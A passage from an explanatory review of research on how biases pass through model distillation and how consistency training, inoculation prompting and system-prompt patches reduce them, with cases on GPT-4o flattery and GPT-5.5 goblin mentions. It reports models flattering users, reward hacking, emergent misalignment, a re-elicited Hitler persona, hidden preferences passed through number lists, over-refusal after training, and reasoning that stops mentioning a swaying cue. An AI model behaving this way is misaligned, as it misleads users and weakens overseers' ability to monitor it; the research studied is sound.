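About 2% of positions in the science answers held divergence tokens. The most common ones were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting symbols, with no obvious connection to safety. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on its context. For example, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

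Some of the words that best separated the teachers also occur in the endings they had learned. "Spread" and "round" marked the harm-accepting teacher, which had learned to treat spread harm as lighter and to round risks down. "Hold" and "alone" marked the harm-avoiding teacher, which had learned to hold a risky change and to decide on the harm alone. So part of the signal may be a verbal habit from training, though Tang and Yen did not test this.

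They then retrained the students without the divergence tokens in the loss, and compared this with leaving out the same number of random tokens:

| Left out of the loss | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random tokens | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out divergence tokens reduced the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out random tokens, without significantly changing accuracy on new science questions. The result for Granite is fairly convincing, because the remaining gap of 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of its ordinary runs, where no tokens were left out. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less convincing, because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7 points.

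The gap can also shrink without improving safety. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-avoiding teacher's student fell from 58.7% to 51.3%, while the harm-accepting teacher's student barely changed, from 31.0% to 31.7%. For Granite, however, the harm-accepting teacher's student improved from 28.1% to 36.8%.

Some of the remaining signal may lie in tokens that the definition excludes. Two teachers can agree on the most likely token but give it different probabilities, which affects the text because the teachers sample their tokens. The method also requires a second teacher with a contrasting bias, which a developer with one suspect model would have to create.

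### Rewriting the answers and repairing the students

Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the bias, as it should have if the bias depended on their exact wording. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model rewrite the Qwen teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more than students of the harm-accepting one. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of the words from divergence positions were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of words from random positions.

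The results depended heavily on which model rewrote the answers. Granite's gap was 22 points when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote them, 15 when Ministral did, and 7 when Granite did. Rewriting could also introduce a new bias. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the original model's answers after another model had rewritten them. Its harm avoidance ended 14.5 points below its starting level with Ministral's rewrites and 18.6 points above it with Granite's. That 33-point difference is larger than any gap between the two biased teachers' students in the main experiment.

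Replacing biased answers was more reliable. When the original model's answers replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B was no longer significantly different from a student taught by the original model alone. Granite required replacing three quarters of the answers. However, a developer who has an unbiased teacher could use it to generate all the answers.

Tang and Yen also tried to repair the students after distillation, using 5,000 examples for each method. One method was fine-tuning on answers from a general safety dataset. Another was DPO on pairs of safer and less safe answers to the same requests. A targeted form of DPO used conflicts between goals and safety, written in the style of ManagerBench. Harm avoidance changed as follows:

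| Student and teacher | Before repair | Safety fine-tuning | General DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original model | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite, original model | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite, harm-accepting | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Both kinds of DPO made every student more careful, but the harm-accepting teacher's students remained less careful than the others. General DPO reduced the difference from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Targeted DPO did not reduce it for Qwen2.5-7B.

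DPO can still outweigh an inherited bias without erasing it. After general DPO, Granite avoided harm far more often than the unrepaired student of the original model, even though Granite's teacher had accepted harm. Its rate of choosing the practical option when only property was at stake also fell, from 92.7% to 75.4%. Safety fine-tuning backfired, lowering harm avoidance below 8% in every student and making them comply with more harmful requests.

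### Whether a correction survives distillation

A desirable bias can also survive distillation, as it did in the harm-avoiding teacher's students. But corrections that require a model to get difficult cases right seem harder to pass on. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied this in text and image classifiers, which are much simpler than chat models.

Each of the four datasets contains a misleading shortcut. In one, the model has to tell land birds from water birds but may rely on the background instead. In another, it has to recognise blond hair in photographs but may rely on the person's sex. The other two are text datasets. In one, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, whether two questions mean the same thing. In both, it may instead check whether the sentences share words.

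Cheng and colleagues tested eight methods of discouraging such shortcuts. One trains a deliberately weak model to pick up the shortcut, then uses that model's confidence to adjust how the main model learns. Another retrains only the final layer of an existing classifier, on data that represents all groups equally.

They then distilled the corrected teachers into students of various sizes. On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary examples and 7.3 points below on hard examples, where the shortcut tends to fail. Compared with students trained directly with the same correction method, distilled students did slightly better on ordinary examples but about the same on hard ones, so they relied more on shortcuts overall.

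The correction transferred best when the teacher and student were similar in size. A bigger teacher did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. For the smallest students under standard training, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up widened the gap between ordinary and hard examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models of similar size extract similar features, while a small student may be unable to learn what a much larger teacher has learned.

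Another possible explanation is that the shortcut and the proper rule give the same answer on most ordinary examples in the training data, so a student can match its teacher without learning the rule. Consistent with this, the students' internal states resembled the teachers' more closely on ordinary examples than on hard ones, especially in the middle and later layers.

The researchers tried three remedies, which reduced the average difference between teacher and student:

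| Method | Ordinary examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Better training data | 2.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Distilling in steps through intermediate sizes | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Starting the student with the teacher's weights | 4.7 points | 6.5 points |

Better data helped most. For images, this meant equal numbers from each group, and for text, generated examples filtered to weaken the shortcuts.

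Context distillation usually has two of these advantages already, because the teacher and student start with the same size and weights. The developer still has to choose the data. To distil an instruction against judging applicants by their names, for example, a developer would need training questions that a biased model and a fair one would answer differently.

### Why more data does not remove a consistent error

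More examples from the same teacher reduce only random errors. In the shopping example, a student that estimates the teacher's 60% rate from 100 recommendations will typically miss it by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 recommendations it will miss by about half a point, but it will be no closer to the fair rate of 50%.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove a result of this kind for a class of regression problems, in which models predict numbers. Their teacher smooths out too much detail, and always to the same degree. They compare a student that matches the teacher's predictions with one that uses the teacher to estimate the student's own errors. In the worst case, the average squared errors satisfy:

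Matching the teacher: error ≥ c₁ × R²

Estimating the student's errors: error ≤ c₀ × R² × ( σ² / (n × R²) )^( 2β / (2α + 1) )

Here n is the number of examples with known answers, σ² is the amount of random noise in those answers, and R limits how complex the true pattern can be. The positive numbers α and β describe the teacher's and student's data, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The first bound doesn't contain n, so the error never falls below a fixed level, even if the developer tunes the student perfectly. The second bound approaches zero as n grows.

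The method repeatedly compares the student's predictions with the known answers, trains the teacher to predict the differences, and uses the teacher's predictions to correct the student. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the teacher predicts only 80% of any quantity. A student that copies the teacher stays at 80. A student that starts at 0 and uses the teacher to estimate its error also moves to 80 at first. Its remaining error is then 20, of which the teacher predicts 16, so the student moves to 96 and then to 99.2. The teacher's distortion matters less each round because it applies to a smaller error.

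This wouldn't work for every bias. A teacher that added 10 to every estimate, whatever the true error, would still mislead the student by 10. The method also needs examples with known right answers, which are often unavailable for social biases.

In an image classification experiment, copying the teacher worked slightly better than estimating errors when the new images were mildly distorted, but worse under heavier distortion, especially with the more biased of two teachers. The researchers did not test language models.

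Training on more data can make students more likely to pick up a teacher's hidden preference. Dong and colleagues prompted teachers to love one of 16 animals and trained students on number lists the teachers generated. The students' preference increased most for the teacher's favourite in only 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 lists, but in 14 with 40,000. Smaller datasets often pushed students towards a related animal, such as a lion when the teacher loved tigers. Repeating the same lists transferred the preference less effectively than adding new ones.

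The same happened when a prompt told the teacher to be evil. The teacher's students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after training on 10,000 number lists and to 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who tests a student trained on a small sample may therefore badly underestimate the bias that the full dataset will produce.

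## Using prompts during training to remove sycophancy and other biases

Prompts can also help to remove a bias that is already in a model's weights. Many models answer a question correctly until the user mentions a preference for a wrong answer. The weights contain both behaviours, so a developer can collect the model's answers to neutral questions and train it to give the same answers after the user has stated an opinion.

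James Chua and colleagues developed this method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models.

### One question, step by step

One example question asks what 2 + 2 is and offers (A) 5 and (B) 4. The developer first asks it as it stands and keeps the model's answer, say B. The developer then adds a line in which the user says that they like answer A and asks what the model thinks. The question with the opinion becomes the training input, and B becomes the answer to learn. The model fine-tunes once through a large set of such pairs, with this loss:

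Loss = −log q(y | x, opinion), where y comes from p(y | x)

Here p is the original model, which sees only the question x, and q is the model in training, which also sees the opinion.

Suppose the original model picks B 95% of the time on the neutral question but only 60% of the time once the user favours A. Most of the collected answers are B, and training on each of them raises the model's score for B. About one in twenty is A, which raises the score for A instead. These effects balance when the model picks B 95% of the time despite the user's opinion. Averaged over many collected answers, the loss equals a constant plus the forward KL divergence from the original model's answer distribution on the neutral question to the trained model's distribution when it sees the opinion. BCT is therefore a form of context distillation in which the student, rather than the teacher, sees the extra text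 and learns to ignore it.

The developer doesn't need to know the right answers, and the training data never goes out of date, because the current model writes it.

Irpan and colleagues also introduced a version that works on the model's internal state instead of its answers, called activation consistency training (ACT):

Loss = average over layers and positions of ‖ h(x, opinion) − h_original(x) ‖²

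The comparison covers only the final text that the two prompts share. Before training, the researchers tested whether the idea could work by copying the internal state from the neutral question into the smallest Gemma model while it read the version with the user's opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the state at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

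### Results on Gemini and Gemma

The test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy with no suggestion.

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
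| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT did about equally well, with gains of roughly 10 to 15 points and little change in ability. Gemini, the strongest model, had less room to improve. BCT removed about a quarter of its remaining sycophancy and lowered its accuracy by about a point. ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. BCT also protected models better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), though it made Gemini refuse harmless requests more often.

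The results depended on which model wrote the training answers. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, it avoided the user's wrong answer only 81.4% of the time and its accuracy fell to 66.4%. They also tried DPO, with the neutral answer as the preferred one and the swayed answer as the rejected one. This gave the best result on the smallest Gemma model (72.0%) but made Gemini much more sycophantic (73.0%).

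### When the neutral answers are already sycophantic

BCT and ACT copy whatever the model does on neutral questions, so any bias it shows there remains, as in other forms of distillation. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that the bias can even grow. They first made several open models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The user was always right in these conversations, but the fine-tuned models also confirmed wrong answers.

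Consistency training then raised the rate at which these models confirmed wrong answers, by an average of 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it.

The neutral questions could teach sycophancy even though they contained no proposed answer to agree with. Africa and Mani observed that the sycophantic models wrote to a rigid template of validation and praise. The models probably used this template on neutral questions as well, and consistency training then reinforced it. More generally, Africa and Mani argue that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and weakens behaviour that varies. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, took many different forms, and the same two methods cut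 it by about 50 points.

Africa and Mani say their result differs from the earlier one because Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants. These usually answer neutral questions without flattery, so training copied good behaviour. Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama models supports this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models but barely changed it in versions that had already had instruction and preference training. They recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before using consistency training. A model that already flatters everyone, as GPT-4o did for a time in 2025, would be a poor source of neutral answers.

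### Correct opinions lose influence too

The training loss is lowest when the user's opinion has no effect, but users are sometimes right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measured the resulting harm in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It compared BCT, ACT, a method that matches the model's attention patterns, and a method that matches how often the model picks each suggested answer.

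The test used questions that the models got wrong on their own, and added a suggestion of either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models adopted each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they adopted both far less often. Depending on the method, adoption of correct suggestions fell by between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than adoption of wrong ones.

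The original models were therefore not very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones either. Consistency training failed to teach them this skill, but it removed little of the ability they already had. How much this matters in practice depends on the users. A model that helps experts in their own field could lose more by ignoring their correct opinions than it gains by resisting their wrong ones.

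Gupta and colleagues tried to fix BCT using the known right answers. They kept the model's neutral answer when it was right, replaced it when it was wrong but the suggestion was right, and dropped the rest of the examples. Correct suggestions kept more of their influence than under ordinary BCT, but so did wrong ones. The researchers had hoped the method's effect on correct suggestions would be at most half its effect on wrong ones. On Gemma, the ratio was 1.26 for ordinary BCT and 1.06 for the modified version.

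The correction was also narrower than it appeared in the original tests. All the training suggestions came before the question. In tests with the suggestion at the very end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and BCT made Llama more sycophantic than it had been originally. Placing the training suggestions at four different positions made BCT work on suggestions at the end as well, but on Llama it halved BCT's effect on suggestions at the start.

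Some of BCT's benefit may come simply from training a model on its own neutral answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on such answers with no opinions in the prompts, and this achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in sycophancy for the kind of suggestion used in BCT's training. But the same control made Llama more sycophantic.

Attention heads move information from one part of a text to another, and the researchers also studied the ones that carry a suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the neutral question corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had therefore weakened the mechanism's effect without removing the mechanism.

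These models were small and answered with a single letter. But Gupta and colleagues cite work by Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in much the same way as BCT and found that they also agreed less with users who were right. Qian Wang and colleagues may have a remedy. They used reinforcement learning with suggestions that were right half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Their models kept their performance when the suggestion was right. However, this method requires questions with known answers, and one of the main attractions of consistency training is that it doesn't.

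### Influence that the model stops mentioning

BCT trains a model to write its whole response, including any reasoning, as if the user had expressed no opinion. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made a Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B less likely to mention a suggestion when it still changed their answer. Someone checking the reasoning for signs of bias would therefore miss a larger share of the answers that the bias had changed.

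Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and leaves the wording free. It is the fourth of the methods that Gupta and colleagues compared. Each sampled response receives this reward:

Reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that pick the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, and p_ref is the share when it is absent. T is 1 for a response that picks the suggested answer and 0 for any other. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response that picks the suggested answer receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response receives +0.14. When p equals p_ref, every reward is zero.

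Rate matching reduced sycophancy less than BCT did on the type of suggestion used in training. On average across five other types, it did about as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT-OSS. The models mostly kept mentioning the suggestions that swayed them, although GPT-OSS did so less often for the type used in training. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each.

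Using prompts during training can also replace one bias with another. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma this way, the model answered D to 54% of questions that contained no suggested answer. A model that nearly always answers D will rarely follow a suggestion of A, B or C, so part of Gemma's apparent resistance to sycophancy was just a tendency to answer D.

### Averaging over the order of the options

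Some features of a prompt should never affect the answer, and for these it doesn't matter that consistency training can't tell good cues from bad ones. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is one. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, put each question to a model with the options in every possible order and averaged the results:

P(a | x) = average over all orders σ of P(a | x, σ)

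The researchers averaged a model's probabilities for each answer across both orders, then trained a student to match the average by minimising the KL divergence from it. For example, if the model gave an answer 80% probability when it came first and 40% when it came second, the student was trained to give it 60% in either order.

Averaging over every order of K options takes K! runs per question, so with four options the teacher answers each question 24 times. The student answers each question once, so the developer needs the 24 runs only for the training questions.

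The benefit of averaging depends on how sensitive the model was to order. Averaging raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters from 61.2% to 68.3% on a reading test, but a FlanT5 model that was much less sensitive to order gained only 0.6 points on the same test. Students with 330 million parameters could outperform their much larger teachers when the teachers answered without averaging. For harder tasks, Liusie and colleagues also trained a student that receives one unaveraged answer from the large model and corrects it.

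Averaging removes only the bias that comes from order. A shopping assistant that favours product A wherever it appears in the list would still favour it after averaging, and so would the student.

### Asking for the bias during training

The methods so far need a source of unbiased answers. A developer may instead have data that teaches a useful skill and a bad habit in the same examples, such as correct mathematics accompanied by flattery. In October 2025, two teams independently published a way to use such data, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues in *Inoculation Prompting* and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues in a paper whose title begins with the same words. Both teams left the answers unchanged and added a request for the bad habit to the training prompts. When they removed the request after training, the models showed much less of the habit than models trained without the request.

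Inoculation prompting is close to the reverse of context distillation. With C as the prompt, x as the question and q as the student, the two methods are:

Context distillation: y comes from a teacher that sees x and C; loss = −log q(y | x)

Inoculation prompting: y comes from the flawed data; loss = −log q(y | x, C)

After context distillation or inoculation, the developer uses the student without the prompt. Context distillation also omits the prompt from the student's input during training, so the weights have to learn to reproduce its effect. Inoculation includes the prompt during training, and because the prompt already produces much of the bad habit, the weights learn less of it.

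As a rough calculation, suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and 90% of the answers in its training data are flattering. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's rate to 90%. If a request for flattery raises the rate to 80% before training, then training with that request only has to move it from 80% to 90%, a shift of 0.81 in log-odds. Assuming training shifts the log-odds equally with and without the request, the model ends at about 49% without it. If the request instead raises the initial rate to 95%, which is higher than the rate in the data, training reduces flattery, and under the same assumption the model ends at about 17% without the request.

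In an online discussion, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers's team gives a similar explanation: the request makes the model behave worse than the examples it learns from, so training does not strengthen the unwanted behaviour. The team's experiments partly support this. Requests that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the team's five cases. In the fifth, the model ignored every request, so the researchers could not predict which would work.

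### What inoculation removed

Tan and colleagues showed the effect most clearly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to do both. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

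Wichers and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy with the same kind of data on greatest common divisors that Africa and Mani used later. The training answers praised the user and confirmed a correct solution, and a small Gemma model learned from them to confirm wrong solutions too. Adding a statement to the training prompts that the user's solution was correct usually reduced this, but slightly lowered accuracy on the task. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but mostly failed to reduce sycophancy.

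In the same experiment, the researchers also trained a model in the ordinary way and then, at the time of use, warned it that the user might be wrong. The best of seven warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly, and less than prompting during training did.

Another experiment trained a Llama model on restaurant reviews in which those that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. The model learned this shortcut and did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy. Naming an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, helped much less.

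Inoculation can greatly reduce more general misbehaviour. After training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, some models behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculating with a strong request reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

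The result for sycophancy is less secure. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that a good assistant must reject a false claim and give the right answer, not just stop agreeing with it. Inoculated models rarely did both on a version of the divisor test rebuilt so that models couldn't rely on shortcuts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Wichers and colleagues counted how often the model agreed with a wrong solution and measured its ability on separate questions where the user proposed no solution.

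Part of the benefit may also come from changing the prompt between training and use. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt. Without the prompt, the model then shows less of everything it learned, including the skills the developer wanted. Varying the wording of the request restored the wanted behaviour but also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant or placebo prompts did much worse than real requests in several of these experiments, but a fair test of inoculation still has to include an arbitrary fixed prompt as a control.

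### When the trait comes back

Inoculation ties a trait to a request, and the trait can return when something in a prompt resembles that request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the resulting model almost never claimed to be Hitler without this prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it.

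Other prompts also brought the persona back, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A developer who wrote an instruction against a remaining bias in an inoculated model could therefore make the bias worse. However, the results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the persona returned only when the later prompt was very close to the one used in training.

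*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal state that each prompt produced with the state during inoculated training. Similarity between these states was a better predictor of a trait's return than similarity of wording or meaning, although the study covered only two behaviours in Qwen models. A developer with access to the weights could use the comparison to choose which prompts to test.

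Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had models give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions on request, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers with the request still in the prompt. When later tests included the request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on a Qwen model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the request, or asked for the opposite, did not cause misaligned answers after GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. The advantage of using a model's own answers did not appear in every model.

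Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. Alex Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that general requests work well in that setting, while fine-tuning on existing data needs requests that describe the exact fault. Developers can only write a specific request for a bias they already know about, so they can't use one against the hidden preferences described earlier. The model may also refuse to do what the request says. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, and the researchers tried ten rewordings to find a stronger one.

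The two approaches in this section can be combined. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training an inoculated model to respond the same way when the original request is in the prompt as when it is absent. The model is thus trained to ignore the request, as it is trained to ignore the user's opinion in ordinary BCT.

A small number of clean examples can also help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% showed only the wanted one. They added the request only to the mixed examples. They gave the clean examples a variety of other prompts and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six experiments, including one on sycophancy in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, models trained this way showed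 less of the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait.

The developer has to sort the examples carefully. Leaving flawed examples in the clean set made the unwanted trait appear much more often, while adding the request to clean examples did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it. The models still showed the trait when a prompt asked for it directly, but replacing half of the flawed answers paired with the request with clean ones roughly halved this effect.

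## Flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5.5, both patched with a prompt

All of these methods need new training, which takes time, but a company can change a system prompt within hours. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes system prompts as a quick way to "patch" unwanted behaviour without the expense of more fine-tuning. Companies still use them this way. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows how xAI revised the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function over one week in July 2025.

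OpenAI has used a prompt to patch ChatGPT's models at least twice, for flattery in 2025 and for a habit of mentioning goblins in 2026. It later traced both biases to training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* recounts that over the weekend social media users posted many examples of ChatGPT flattering them, and that Altman responded to the complaints late on Sunday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

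OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt before and after the change, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The patch removed an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", and added the instruction "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

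### Whether the fault was in the prompt or the weights

The first explanation came from Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the company had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. If he was right, the problem was not in the weights, the new prompt fixed it completely, and OpenAI did not need to bring back the old model.

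OpenAI later attributed the sycophancy to training. ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the balance of rewards can be enough for training to start pushing a model towards flattery. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.65.

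On this account, the bias was in the weights and the new prompt only corrected for it. The evidence mostly favours this account. Willison added to his post that OpenAI had since confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The decision to restore the old weights would also make little sense if the prompt were the whole problem.

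The old prompt may still have contributed, because a model newly rewarded for pleasing people might follow an instruction to match their mood more strongly than the old model did. To find out, OpenAI would have had to test the old and new models, each with both the old and new prompts. A distilled prompt requires the same kind of four-way comparison. Neither OpenAI's May account nor its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, includes one. In the first statement, OpenAI promised to refine both training techniques and system prompts.

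### The day between the patch and the rollback

OpenAI writes that it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but gives no figures for how much flattery the change removed. Its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

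The patched version of the new model was in general use for only a day or two, so outsiders had little time to measure it either. After the rollback, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them.

Later research gives some idea of what such a patch can do. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to put accuracy first. In 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy, the models' failure rates ranged from 26.2% to 64.4% with the ordinary prompt. The accuracy prompt clearly lowered every model's failure rate.

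But the accuracy prompt also made the models more paternalistic in the 110 test scenarios where the user deserved some validation. About half of these new failures were severe, which was not true of the sycophancy that remained. OpenAI's patch for GPT-4o may have had a similar side effect, though the prompts and models were different.

*FIGS* also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, so a company that tested its patch only with single questions would miss most of them.

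The rollback was also limited, because restoring old weights restores any bias they contained. Altman had complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", in a message that Willison preserved, but the rollback removed only the latest one. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, reports much more flattery from GPT-4o than from the later GPT-5.4. The rate of positive affirmation was 88.6% for GPT-4o and 61.7% for GPT-5.4, and the rate of attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas was 45.1% and 6.7%, respectively. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before this test, so the figures presumably describe another version of GPT-4o.

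### A reward for sounding nerdy

The goblins came from a feature that let ChatGPT users choose a personality, each of which was a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality, quoted in part in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. The quoted part does not mention goblins or any other creature.

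The company first noticed the habit after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

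The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI then looked at the reinforcement learning. It compared the scores that one reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, gave to different responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without. OpenAI had not meant to reward these words, but the signal rewarded playfulness, and creature metaphors apparently counted as playful.

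This explains the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the ones elsewhere, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. However, it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, mentions might rise from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The second increase is much smaller in percentage points, but both are a shift of about 1.1 in log-odds. Training therefore seems to have changed something the model uses in both conditions, while the prompt kept its separate effect. The additive assumption in the shopping example predicts this pattern.

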